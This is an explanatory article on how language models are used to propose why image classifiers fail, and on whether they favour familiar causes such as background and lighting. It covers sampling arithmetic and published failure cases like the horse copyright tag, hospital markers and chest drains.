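# Bias toward familiar causes when language models propose why a classifier fails

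## How language models are used to explain a classifier's errors

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as species of animal or the presence or absence of a disease. Engineers train it on thousands or millions of labelled pictures, and it learns whatever patterns separate the labels, including some that nobody intended. Its mistakes therefore tend to be concentrated in certain kinds of pictures. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time overall may fail on half the pictures taken at night. Researchers use the term "error slice" for a group of inputs that share a describable feature and on which the model errs unusually often.

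People used to look for error slices by scrolling through misclassified pictures until they noticed a pattern. Since about 2022, researchers have given more of this work to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary words. The language model, or a software agent built on one, is called the auditor, and the classifier it examines is called the subject model. The auditor produces failure hypotheses, which are testable statements that the subject model does worse, or relies on the wrong cue, when some feature is present or absent.

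In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim, Mo and colleagues found that a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in a thousand categories, tends to label an ant as a bee when there is a flower in the picture. Flowers appear more often with bees than with ants in the training photographs, so a flower pushes the classifier toward "bee". Suppose an engineer who knows only that the classifier does badly on ants asks an auditor why. The auditor could reasonably suggest that the ants are too small in the frame, the photographs are blurred, the light is poor or the background is unusual, and might or might not mention flowers.

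### Proposing and testing

Most auditing systems run the same basic loop. The auditor proposes hypotheses, and the system finds or generates images that match each one, tests the subject model on those images, and keeps the hypotheses that the results support. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this approach "generate-and-verify". In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) apply a version of it to bird photographs and medical scans.

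Some methods propose causes of a classifier's errors by examining pictures. VisDiff, introduced by Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), compares two sets of pictures, such as those a classifier got wrong and those it got right. It automatically captions 20 pictures from each set and asks the language model GPT-4 for ten concepts that fit the first set better than the second. It does this three times, with new pictures each time. Kim and colleagues use a simpler method. They caption the misclassified pictures and extract the recurring words, which is how they found "flower". *What could go wrong?* (2024) starts without pictures to propose causes, using a broad list of sentences about visual conditions written by a person or generated by a language model.

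Most systems use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a phrase, for the matching step. In the ant case, the system would rank the ant photographs by how well each fits "an ant on a flower". If the dataset has too few matching photographs, a text-to-image model can generate more. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) describes this approach, which measures the classifier's failure rate on pictures generated from the hypothesis's description.

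The next step is to test each hypothesis against the subject model's performance. *What could go wrong?* uses the simplest rule, under which a sentence describes a failure mode if the model's average performance on the matching pictures is below its average on all pictures by more than a set margin. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule, that errors must become more likely as pictures fit the hypothesis more strongly. The choice of rule can determine whether a hypothesis is accepted. Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff on the ImageNet pictures that two common classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, both got wrong, and one of the two top descriptions was "people interacting with objects". They checked it with a separate person detector. ResNet-50 scored 67.24% on pictures with people and 69.96% on pictures without, and ResNet-101 scored 68.75% and 72.30%. These gaps of roughly three points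 supported the hypothesis, but an engineer who required a five-point margin would have rejected it.

Testing is good at clearing away rubbish. When Kim and colleagues captioned misclassified photographs of waterbirds, the recurring words included "bamboo" and "forest" but also "bird" and "species". The last two fit the correctly classified pictures just as well, so their scores came out near zero, against 2.85 for "bamboo", and the test discarded them. What testing cannot do is add anything. If nobody proposes flowers, then no amount of careful measurement of blur, light and size will bring flowers up. The chance of finding a cause is a product:

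P(found) = P(proposed) × P(tested, if proposed) × P(passes, if tested)

None of the factors can exceed 1, so their product can't exceed the first factor, which covers proposing the cause. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems for laboratory science. It argues that agents that criticise and re-rank ideas only reorder what the underlying model has already produced. The paper is a position paper, but this part of its argument is close to arithmetic.

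Testing the candidates still matters. On the hardest image pairs in their benchmark, Dunlap and colleagues found that adding VisDiff's ranking stage raised the score for its top answer from 0.54 to 0.61, and the score for the best of its top five answers from 0.68 to 0.80. Good candidates were already in the pool, and the ranking moved them up.

Test results can also inform a language model's next suggestions. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) presents a system that uses the failures found so far to guide its search for more test images, which turned up more failures than searching by topic name alone. But if a classifier fails on photographs of flowers, tests of only blur and lighting give an auditor little reason to suggest flowers. Testing "plants in the picture" would be more useful, because it would include most of the flower photographs, and an engineer who looked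 at them would probably recognize the cause.

### Stock causes and dataset-specific causes

A stock cause is one that almost anyone who has read about machine learning would think of. It belongs to one of the categories mentioned most often in writing about the field: background, lighting, pose, gender and skin tone. A dataset-specific cause comes from how a particular dataset was collected or labelled, and is hard to guess from the task alone.

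In 2019 researchers built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by imitating the original collection procedure as closely as they could, but models trained on ImageNet were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. When Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare the two sets, the top description for the newer one was "photos taken from Instagram". Part of ImageNetV2 dates from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing fast, and the original is older. For the category "horizontal bar", the newer set includes photographs of the men's event at the 2012 Olympics. Dunlap and colleagues conjecture that the difference in dates contributed to the drop in accuracy, but they did not prove it. Someone told only that the task was to classify objects would not have thought of this explanation.

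The difference between familiar and unfamiliar causes is a matter of degree. When a classifier mistakes an ant for a bee because there is a flower behind it, the cause is the background, which is the most familiar category. But the link between flowers and bees depends on what the ImageNet photographs show, though someone who knows about insects might guess it. People in the picture are a similar case. Whether a cause can be guessed also depends on who is guessing and when, because a peculiarity that was unguessable when first reported can become common knowledge after enough papers repeat it.

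The distinction between stock and less familiar causes is easy to confuse with two others. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) interviewed engineers and sorted errors into those that come from the data distribution, such as rare cases and misleading correlations, and those that come from the inherent difficulty of the task, such as hidden or tiny objects. A misleading correlation with gender belongs to the first group and is also a stock cause. Zhang and colleagues separate knowledge-driven hypotheses, which come from the task description and the language model's general knowledge, from data-driven ones, which come from the subject model's inputs, errors or scores. An auditor can look at the data and still propose a stock cause such as "poor lighting", sometimes correctly.

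Even so, hypotheses from different sources tend to differ in content. For a bicycle detector, Zhang and colleagues give "bicycle at night" and "bicycle lying on the ground" as knowledge-driven hypotheses. Their data-driven example is only a placeholder, which refers to "dataset-specific contextual configurations" that occur alongside bicycles. Anyone can list stock causes like the first two in advance, but filling in the placeholder requires looking at the dataset. Chen and colleagues consider generic requests to a language model, such as "give me some attributes related to humans", unlikely to capture the subtle distinctions that matter, so they also show the model pairs of images from the dataset and ask what differs.

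### Proposals as draws from a distribution

If an engineer puts the same question to a language model twice, the answers usually differ, because the model picks its words partly at random. It is therefore natural to treat each hypothesis as a draw from a probability distribution, written

q(h | task, prompt, data)

The probability that the auditor proposes hypothesis h depends on the task description, the wording of the request and whatever data the engineer supplies (pictures, captions, lists of errors, scores). The proposal prior, q(h | task, prompt), is the probability that the auditor proposes h before seeing any of that data.

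Researchers sometimes deliberately have a language model propose causes of errors without showing it any examples. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) includes a prompt for hypotheses about when a vision model will report an object that is not in the picture or overlook one that is. The prompt contains no examples of either error, so the language model has to rely on general knowledge and the prompt's wording.

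The wording of a prompt alone can exclude whole categories of causes. *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (2023) asks ChatGPT which uncommon backgrounds a given kind of object can appear in, then uses CLIP to assign each picture to one of the listed backgrounds. For ants, ChatGPT could well suggest flowers, but it would not suggest a batch of mislabelled photographs, because the prompt asks only about backgrounds. For any other kind of cause, q is effectively zero, however many times the prompt is repeated.

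Supplying data should pull q away from the prior, but the prior may still matter. Zhang and colleagues caption their images along attributes that a language model lists from general knowledge, to keep the captions focused. This makes the captions comparable, but it also means that general knowledge influences what the "data-driven" branch can detect.

### What it means to over-propose

A complaint that auditors suggest background and lighting "too often" needs a standard for how often would be right. Take a collection of failing classifiers whose true causes are known. For a category of cause, the over-proposal ratio is

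(category's share of the auditor's proposals) ÷ (category's share of the true causes)

A ratio above 1 means that the auditor over-proposes the category, and a ratio below 1 means that it under-proposes it.

In an invented example, an experimenter has 100 failing classifiers, each with one known cause. Stock causes account for 40 of the failures and dataset-specific causes for 60, but the auditor's proposals are 60% stock and 40% dataset-specific. The ratio of proposed share to actual share is 60/40, or 1.5, for stock causes and 40/60, or about 0.67, for dataset-specific causes.

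The numerator, which measures how often an auditor proposes stock causes, is not enough to show bias. Suppose the proposals stay the same but 80 of the 100 true causes are stock. The ratio drops to 0.75, which means the auditor proposes stock causes such as backgrounds and lighting too rarely, even though they make up most of its proposals. Stock causes may be familiar because they are common. Counting an auditor's proposals is easy, but the denominator requires knowing why a fair sample of classifiers actually fails, which is much harder to determine.

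### How many draws a rare cause needs

The ratio describes shares. Whether an auditor misses a particular cause depends on the probability of that one cause. If each draw has probability s of naming it, and the draws are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is

1 − (1 − s)^n

In the invented example, suppose the 60% of proposals that name stock causes are split evenly among three causes, 20% each, and the other 40% are split evenly among eighty dataset-specific causes, 0.5% each. A given stock cause is almost certain to appear in 50 draws; only about one in 70,000 such sets would omit it. A given dataset-specific cause has about a 22% chance of appearing at least once in 50 draws and about a 92% chance in 500. A 95% chance of seeing a given cause at least once requires 14 draws for a stock cause and 598 for a dataset-specific one.

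Removing the bias would help only modestly. If the auditor's shares matched the true ones, 60% of its proposals would be dataset-specific. Each of the eighty dataset-specific causes would then have a 0.75% chance per draw, and the chance of seeing a given one in 50 draws would rise from 22% to about 31%. Most of the difficulty in this example comes from the number of different things that can go wrong with a particular dataset. A low discovery rate for such causes is therefore weak evidence of bias unless one also knows the ratio.

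Sampling more explanations from the language model may help. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model repeatedly attempt real software repairs. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each, and 56% when it had 250 attempts and only one needed to succeed. Gains like that require an automatic check to identify the successful attempt. An auditing system has a similar check because it can measure the subject model.

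But the formula 1 − (1 − s)^n is a best case. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that coverage falls below it, for the same average s, when attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In their measurements, almost all of the shortfall comes from differences between problems rather than from one draw influencing the next. The same can happen in auditing. Suppose a cause has a 1% chance per draw of being proposed in half of all audits and no chance in the other half, for the same 0.5% average. Fifty draws then find it about 20% of the time, not much worse than before. Five hundred draws find it about 50% of the time instead of 92%, and further draws add almost nothing.

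For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 replies from each of many models to each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies exceeded 0.8, whereas randomly paired replies score between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Bisht and colleagues likewise report that 12 models from four providers converged when asked for scientific hypotheses. Neither experiment concerned failing classifiers, and similar wording can hide different ideas. Still, the results give reason to doubt that 500 replies provide anything like 500 separate chances of finding an unusual cause. VisDiff's prompt asks for ten distinct concepts, but this discourages repetition only within a single reply.

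Data-driven proposing also depends on chance, because the auditor can describe a cause only if the images it is shown include it. *RadDiff* (2026), which adapts VisDiff to radiology, also uses 20 images from each group and warns that candidates drawn from so few may not reflect the most representative differences. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem directly with current open models by mixing growing numbers of other pictures into both groups. Accuracy held steady until about half the pictures were filler and then fell quickly, and no method was reliable when pictures showing the difference were very rare. The paper notes that in one driving dataset only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances. Three rounds of 20 random draws from those vehicles would include an ambulance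 about 0.3% of the time.

### Three ways to miss a cause

When an audit ends without the true cause, there are three places where it can have gone astray, and they call for different repairs.

The language model may never propose the real cause of a classifier's errors. VisDiff failed to tell cupcakes topped with buttercream from those topped with fondant because the captions were too generic to mention the topping, which left the language model with no evidence of the difference. Sampling more proposals, changing the prompt or using better captions might help.

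The auditor may have proposed a cause that the system never tested. HiBug2 drops any group with fewer than ten images, which is a sensible guard against flukes. But if the test set had only seven images of ants on flowers, HiBug2 would drop the hypothesis that flowers cause the errors without testing it. Finding or generating more of these images would fix this.

A correct hypothesis can also fail because the system tests it badly. Dunlap and colleagues report that CLIP often gives low rankings to descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch", because it handles precise location poorly. A better prompt for the auditor would not fix such a test.

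A bias toward familiar causes does harm when the auditor proposes explanations, but other problems can also arise at that stage. The cupcake failure happened because the captions lost detail, so an unbiased auditor would have failed too. These failures look the same in a final ranking, because in each one the true cause is absent or near the bottom. Telling them apart requires the auditor's full list of proposals before any filtering and a record of what the auditor was shown.

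## Familiar and unfamiliar causes in published failure cases

Researchers were publishing explanations of classifier failures long before anyone asked a language model for one. Language models learn from published text, so a model auditing a classifier can draw on these cases even when it has seen no data. The cases also show that real causes can be odd, but several of the most familiar stories have changed as people retold them.

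### Four much-repeated cases

Probably the best-known example of a misleading background is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained it to do this on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the frame. The snow was a planted cause, a cue that experimenters build in so that they know the correct explanation in advance.

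The exercise tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Only 12 students mentioned snow or background as something the classifier might be using, and they also speculated about other patterns. After the students saw which parts of each picture drove the prediction, 25 mentioned it. So people with some training did not reliably guess even the most familiar category of cause after seeing two telling mistakes.

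Later writers often omit that the wolf classifier's failure was planted. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe the classifier as "a high performance system" that calls any canine in the snow a wolf. The original experiment also used a failure that nobody had planted. A classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0% on its own test data but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. The posts contained header information and author names that revealed the correct label. Removing many such features by hand raised the score on the web pages to 69.0%. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same fault.

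The other standard illustration of a misleading background is the cow on a beach, which a classifier fails to recognize because it has seen cows mostly in fields. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) uses a picture of a cow in the water at a beach to illustrate its annotation form. For the general claim that models are brittle to background, it cites *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Anyone who knows where cows usually live could predict this failure without looking at any data, and the example is weak evidence of how often backgrounds cause errors.

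The tank story is less well documented. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ in almost every detail, including the cue the network learned, which may be clouds, the angle of the shadows, the trees or how the film was developed.

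The essay's best candidate for the origin of the tank story is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in Los Angeles in about 1963. The talk was about a network that detected tanks, and Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay found no sign that anyone ever confirmed this, and a report from the project he was probably discussing describes a processing step that removes overall brightness. Fredkin had proposed a familiar cause after a glance at two pictures, and later versions of the story presented it as proven. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists the story as Incident 293, where *Report 422* is the essay that debunks it.

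The 2018 Gender Shades audit, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, documented a real failure in commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2022) summarizes the result as abnormally high error rates on images of Black women. In an audit like this, the auditors first decide which groups to compare, then use the data to test a hypothesis they formed from what they know about the world.

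A search that started from errors later found some of the same causes. The Spotlight method searches a network's internal representations of pictures, where similar pictures lie close together. It looks for a compact region with the highest possible average error, subject to a minimum size. D'Eon and colleagues applied it to a gender classifier they had trained, without using labels for race or age. The five regions it found contained mostly faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Pose, age, lighting and race are all familiar causes, and here the data supported them. However, people named the regions by looking at them, which favours features that people already have words for.

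### Causes that few people would guess

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs in 20 categories. Their average precision on horses was nearly the same, at 81.60% and 80.45% respectively, so the scores did not reveal a problem. The researchers then traced each classifier's output backward and divided it among the pixels to produce a heatmap of the parts that mattered. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom-left corner, where careful inspection revealed a copyright tag.

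*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag. Editing the pictures confirmed that the model relied on the tag. Removing it from a horse picture weakened the model's decision, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Few people would look through all 9,963 photographs in the dataset, but a program showed where to look, and a person then recognized the tag. The watermark that researchers have linked to ImageNet's "carton" category is a similar cue, because it also comes from the source of the pictures and is unrelated to the object.

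The same heatmaps also showed that the Fisher vector model recognized boats largely by the water beneath them, a background effect that anyone might suggest. The heatmaps did not require a list of possible causes, and they revealed this easily guessed cue as readily as the strange one.

People can miss a cue even when they inspect the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues had checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand before they wrote a program that sorts similar heatmaps into groups. One group of aeroplane pictures stood out because the neural network was relying on the borders. The network accepts only square inputs, so the software had padded the edges, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. An auditor reasoning from the task could easily have suggested blue sky as the cause. That hypothesis might have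 passed a test, but it would have led the engineer to examine the photographs when the fault was in the code that prepared them.

In the hospital-marker case, researchers suspected the general cause in advance and found the details in the data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, asked whether a classifier trained on X-rays from one hospital system would work in another. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

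They tested whether classifiers exploit such a difference by varying the pneumonia rates at the two sites in the training data. When the rates were equal, the classifier's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same two sites and 0.732 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the classifier used the hospital to predict the disease, and its AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the same sites but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

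How the classifier recognized the hospital is less clear. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image showed up in heatmaps, but these came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify hospitals. Even that network could identify hospitals without the token. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, nearly three-quarters of the image regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images could explain this. Other differences were large. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners whose images were stored with black and white reversed, which the team noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

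Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a pneumothorax classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors and saw that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. Labelling the drains in the test set confirmed the pattern, with an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The gap was not visible in the overall AUC of 0.87 because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the classifier performed worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

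The radiologist could have listed subgroups first and checked each one, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. They point out that such a list covers only the failures its author thought of. Inspecting errors can reveal others, but the inspector has to notice them, and rare groups are easy to overlook. They also tried a simple program that sorts images by the network's internal features. It separated a high-error group, in which 17% of the images had drains, from a low-error group, in which 84% did. Someone would still have had to look at the groups and recognize the drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same program did not separate the known subgroups well.

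Chest drains have since become a fairly well-known cause. Zech and colleagues had already mentioned the risk in 2018, and *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) describes a visual review of ChestX-ray14 for label errors and subtler problems. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) links a gap in accuracy between men and women to drains, a hypothesis the researchers could draw partly from earlier papers. They found that the classifier's confidence in pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had the disease. An auditor that identified only gender would not have explained the gap.

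*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that an apparent demographic gap may arise because the groups have different mixes of conditions. To avoid this, the study draws the same mix of findings and labels for every group.

The evidence that classifiers learn to associate rulers beside skin lesions with cancer is more mixed than the popular story suggests. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* lists rulers, coloured markers and gel bubbles among the objects visible in the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images, and warns that they can create false correlations. The warning is based on looking at the images, so it shows only that a classifier could use rulers as a shortcut. The evidence for marks on the skin is more direct. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding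 Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* describes a study in which such marks raised the melanoma scores of ordinary moles and so increased false alarms.

### Sixteen factors and 2,200 models

The cases above each concern one or a few classifiers. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues instead examined more than 2,200 models on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. Trained annotators compared each image with three typical images from its category and ticked any of 16 factors that made it different. They also described the difference in their own words, and a program used the description to choose one main factor per image. The researchers then computed an error ratio for each factor:

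(error rate on images with the factor) ÷ (error rate on all images)

A ratio of 2 means the model errs twice as often on those images as overall. The table gives the counts for some factors and shows how most models did on them.

| Factor | Images where annotators ticked it | Images where it was the main difference | Most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 | do well |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 | do well |
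| Pattern | 15,401 | 5,938 | do well |
| Colour | 12,995 | 6,138 | do well |
| Subcategory, such as breed | 3,606 | 586 | struggle |
| Texture | 878 | 283 | struggle |
| Another object in the way | 219 | 80 | struggle |

Some less common differences were more harmful than the most common ones. One vision transformer, a widely used type of network, classified 84% of images correctly. Its errors were about twice as likely as the average image to involve texture, an obstruction or an unusual subcategory. Pose was associated with fewer errors than average. Few images differed in lighting, with 515 marked as darker than typical and 95 as brighter.

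Background still matters despite its low error ratio, because it is so often the main difference. For ResNet-50, the ratio for background was only about 1.05 in the team's training runs, but background was the main difference in 29% of images, so the extra errors on those images come to about 1.5% of all the model's errors. Texture had a ratio of about 2.5 but was the main difference in only 0.6% of images, so its extra errors come to a little under 1%. The background label is also broad enough to cover both a cow in an unfamiliar meadow and a cow on a beach, so many harmless changes may hide a few serious ones.

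A more basic limit of the count is that the researchers chose the 16 factors in advance. They checked the list against the annotators' own words, and the 20 most common one-word descriptions, such as "grass", "close-up" and "top-view", all fitted the existing factors. But a cause peculiar to one category would be unlikely to reach the top 20 across a thousand categories. The comparison images could also hide such a cause, because they were the ones ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. If a watermark helped the model, the comparison images would probably carry it too, and an annotator looking for differences would have no reason to mention it.

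The researchers did find one possible cause outside the list on their form, which was inaccurate labels. ImageNet's original labels were least accurate on the factors that were hardest for models, so some of the apparent difficulty with texture and subcategory may come from bad labels.

Familiar causes come easily to people who study why classifiers fail. d'Eon and colleagues argue that practitioners can't anticipate every kind of input on which a model will fail, but the quick examples they give for vision models, "a particular age group, pose, background, lighting condition", are all familiar. The paper also mentions less obvious failures, including sensitivity to medical imaging hardware and essay-scoring software that rewards long, badly written essays. In their own search, the researchers found a failure they had not expected, in which a language model failed on Spanish text in an otherwise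 English dataset. If language models also favor familiar causes, they may have learned to do so from papers like this.

The list of familiar causes also grows. The same paper names demographics, lighting conditions and hospital ID as examples of groups for which auditors already have labels, so the hospital had become a standard thing to check within four years of the pneumonia study.

### From cases to base rates

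It is tempting to count the published cases and treat the result as an estimate of how often each kind of cause occurs. The count depends on two other things as well:

published cases = failures × P(someone finds the cause) × P(someone publishes it, if found)

In the invented example from earlier, 40 failures have stock causes and 60 have dataset-specific ones. If researchers find the cause of half of the stock failures and a tenth of the others, they have 20 stock cases and 6 dataset-specific ones. If they then publish a tenth of the stock cases, because those causes are already well known, and half of the others, the published record contains 2 stock cases and 3 dataset-specific ones, which matches the true stock share of 40%. If they published both kinds at the same rate, 77% of the record would be stock. Nobody has measured how likely each kind of cause is to be found or published, so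 the true shares can't be worked out from the record.

The two biases probably have opposite effects. Odd causes make better stories, as with a horse classifier that relies on copyright tags rather than one that fails in dim light. Familiar causes are easier to find, because people know what to look for and have a name for it. The cases support this second point fairly well. The horse tag went unnoticed for years in a public dataset, and the aeroplane padding remained after a manual review. In the hospital case, the metal token was easy to describe, but the signal spread across the rest of the X-ray still has no good name. A cause that nobody can describe is unlikely to be published.

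Engineers can make a well-known cause of failure rarer by routinely guarding against it, but they have no such routine for a cue they have never heard of. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* notes that engineers now routinely standardize the brightness of training pictures or vary it at random, which makes it harder for a network to rely on overall brightness. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 on pictures with randomly altered colours made it more robust to dark images. An auditor that learned its usual causes from older papers may therefore propose some that have since become rarer.

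Some recent medical work tries to look beyond familiar causes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits usually group patients by recorded attributes, so they can't detect problems in the image signal that no clinical record mentions. *DermArtifactDB*, a dataset from October 2026, labels seven kinds of artifact in public skin images, including rulers, ink and gel bubbles. These labels can show how often rulers appear beside lesions, but measuring how often rulers cause errors would also require testing classifiers. The seven categories were chosen partly because earlier work had documented their effects, so the dataset is better suited to measuring known artifacts than to finding new ones. Estimating the base rate would require choosing a sample of classifiers before anyone knew what was wrong with them, then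 investigating each without starting from a list of familiar causes.

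## What models propose when they see no data

If published cases shape what language models suggest, the effect should be easiest to see when a model sees no data. An engineer can describe the classification task to an auditor model without showing it any pictures, errors or scores, and read the causes it proposes. Some auditing systems work this way by design, so their lists of causes are samples of the proposal prior.

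### From a task description to a bias score

*CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025) introduces a system for people who download a classifier and have no labelled pictures to test it with. The user supplies only a description of the task and the class names.

For each class, a language model first lists attributes that might affect the classifier's accuracy and the values each attribute can take. Guimard and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. For the class "birdhouse", the attributes it listed included shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. The same model then writes a caption for each value, such as "A photo of a spherical birdhouse".

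Next, the system collects 20 pictures for each caption, either through the search engine Bing or by using CLIP to search a collection of about 12 million web images. It treats the caption as the correct label, so nobody has to check the pictures. Finally, it runs the classifier on them and gives each value a bias score:

φ_j = A_j − (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ_{k ≠ j} A_k

Here A_j is the classifier's accuracy on pictures with value j, and n is the number of values the attribute has. The score is the accuracy for one value minus the average accuracy for the others. Suppose a classifier recognizes 80% of rectangular birdhouses, 70% of cylindrical ones and 45% of spherical ones. The score for "spherical" is 0.45 − 0.75, or −0.30, which means the classifier does worse on spherical birdhouses than on the others.

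These scores are rough because there are only 20 pictures per value, so a single picture changes a score by five percentage points. Guimard and colleagues count a difference of more than five points as a bias. If a classifier is right on 80% of minibuses both by day and by night, its scores on 20 random pictures of each will still differ by more than five points over half the time.

### Cheekbones and minibuses

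One test task was to decide whether a face in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, has high cheekbones. Llama proposed eleven attributes: accessories, age, background, camera angle, expression, facial hair, gender, image quality, image resolution, lighting and skin tone. For the ImageNet class "minibus" it proposed ten: angle of view, background, colour, image quality, image resolution, lighting, object size, orientation, reflection and occlusion (something blocking the view).

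Background, camera angle, lighting, image quality and resolution make up about half of each list, and they would suit any photograph. The rest of the cheekbone list would suit almost any question about a face, and the rest of the minibus list almost any object. The suggested colours for a minibus were blue, green and red, the same three as for a birdhouse. Only expression seems to have much to do with cheekbones in particular, since smiling lifts the cheeks.

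The cheekbone list includes all the main stock causes, if camera angle counts as pose. The minibus list omits gender and skin tone but adds nothing specific to minibuses. So the task description changes the proposals, but mostly by indicating what general kind of thing is in the picture.

The familiar suggestions did not always produce the largest scores. Expression had the strongest effect on the cheekbones classifier, which did better on smiling faces and worse on angry ones. Lighting, orientation and reflections had strong effects for the minibus, as did shape for the birdhouse. Of these, only lighting is a stock cause. Nobody has established why these classifiers fail, so an over-proposal ratio can't be calculated from the lists.

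None of the attributes on these lists is specific to the dataset, but the system's design makes that almost inevitable. The language model has no information about where the training pictures came from, and every proposal has to become a caption that a search engine can match, so "a photo of a mislabelled minibus" would not work. The lists therefore show only what a small model proposes when asked for visible attributes, which is narrower than everything it might suggest.

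### How many known biases the system found

Guimard and colleagues scored the system using attributes that people had annotated in CelebA and ImageNet-X, the set of ImageNet pictures labelled with 16 factors. They counted an attribute as a known bias if a classifier's accuracy differed by more than five points between pictures with and without it. A hit means the system detected the bias in the right direction, and a false hit means it detected the bias but got the direction backwards.

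They compared their system with Bias-to-Text, the method of Kim and colleagues that takes keywords from captions of misclassified pictures. It scores each word as follows:

score(word) = similarity(word, misclassified pictures) − similarity(word, correctly classified pictures)

It therefore needs labelled pictures and has access to the errors. The table gives the share of known biases in each category. The ranges cover the two image sources and, for ImageNet-X, four classifiers.

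| Dataset | Method | Hits | False hits | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Classifier-to-Bias | 10.8–12.3% | 6.9–7.8% | 80.8–81.5% |
| CelebA | Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-X | Classifier-to-Bias | 7.5–11.2% | 7.2–12.0% | 76.9–85.1% |
| ImageNet-X | Bias-to-Text | 2.1–2.6% | 1.7–2.2% | 95.3–95.9% |

The system had a serious weakness on ImageNet-X, where false hits outnumbered hits in seven of the eight combinations of classifier and image source. When it detected a known bias there, it did no better than chance at identifying the direction. But the test determines the direction, and the language model only had to name the attribute, so hits and false hits combined are a better measure of the model's performance. By this count, the system identified about 19% of the known biases on CelebA and 15% to 23% on ImageNet-X, compared with about 8% and 4% to 5%, respectively,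 for Bias-to-Text.

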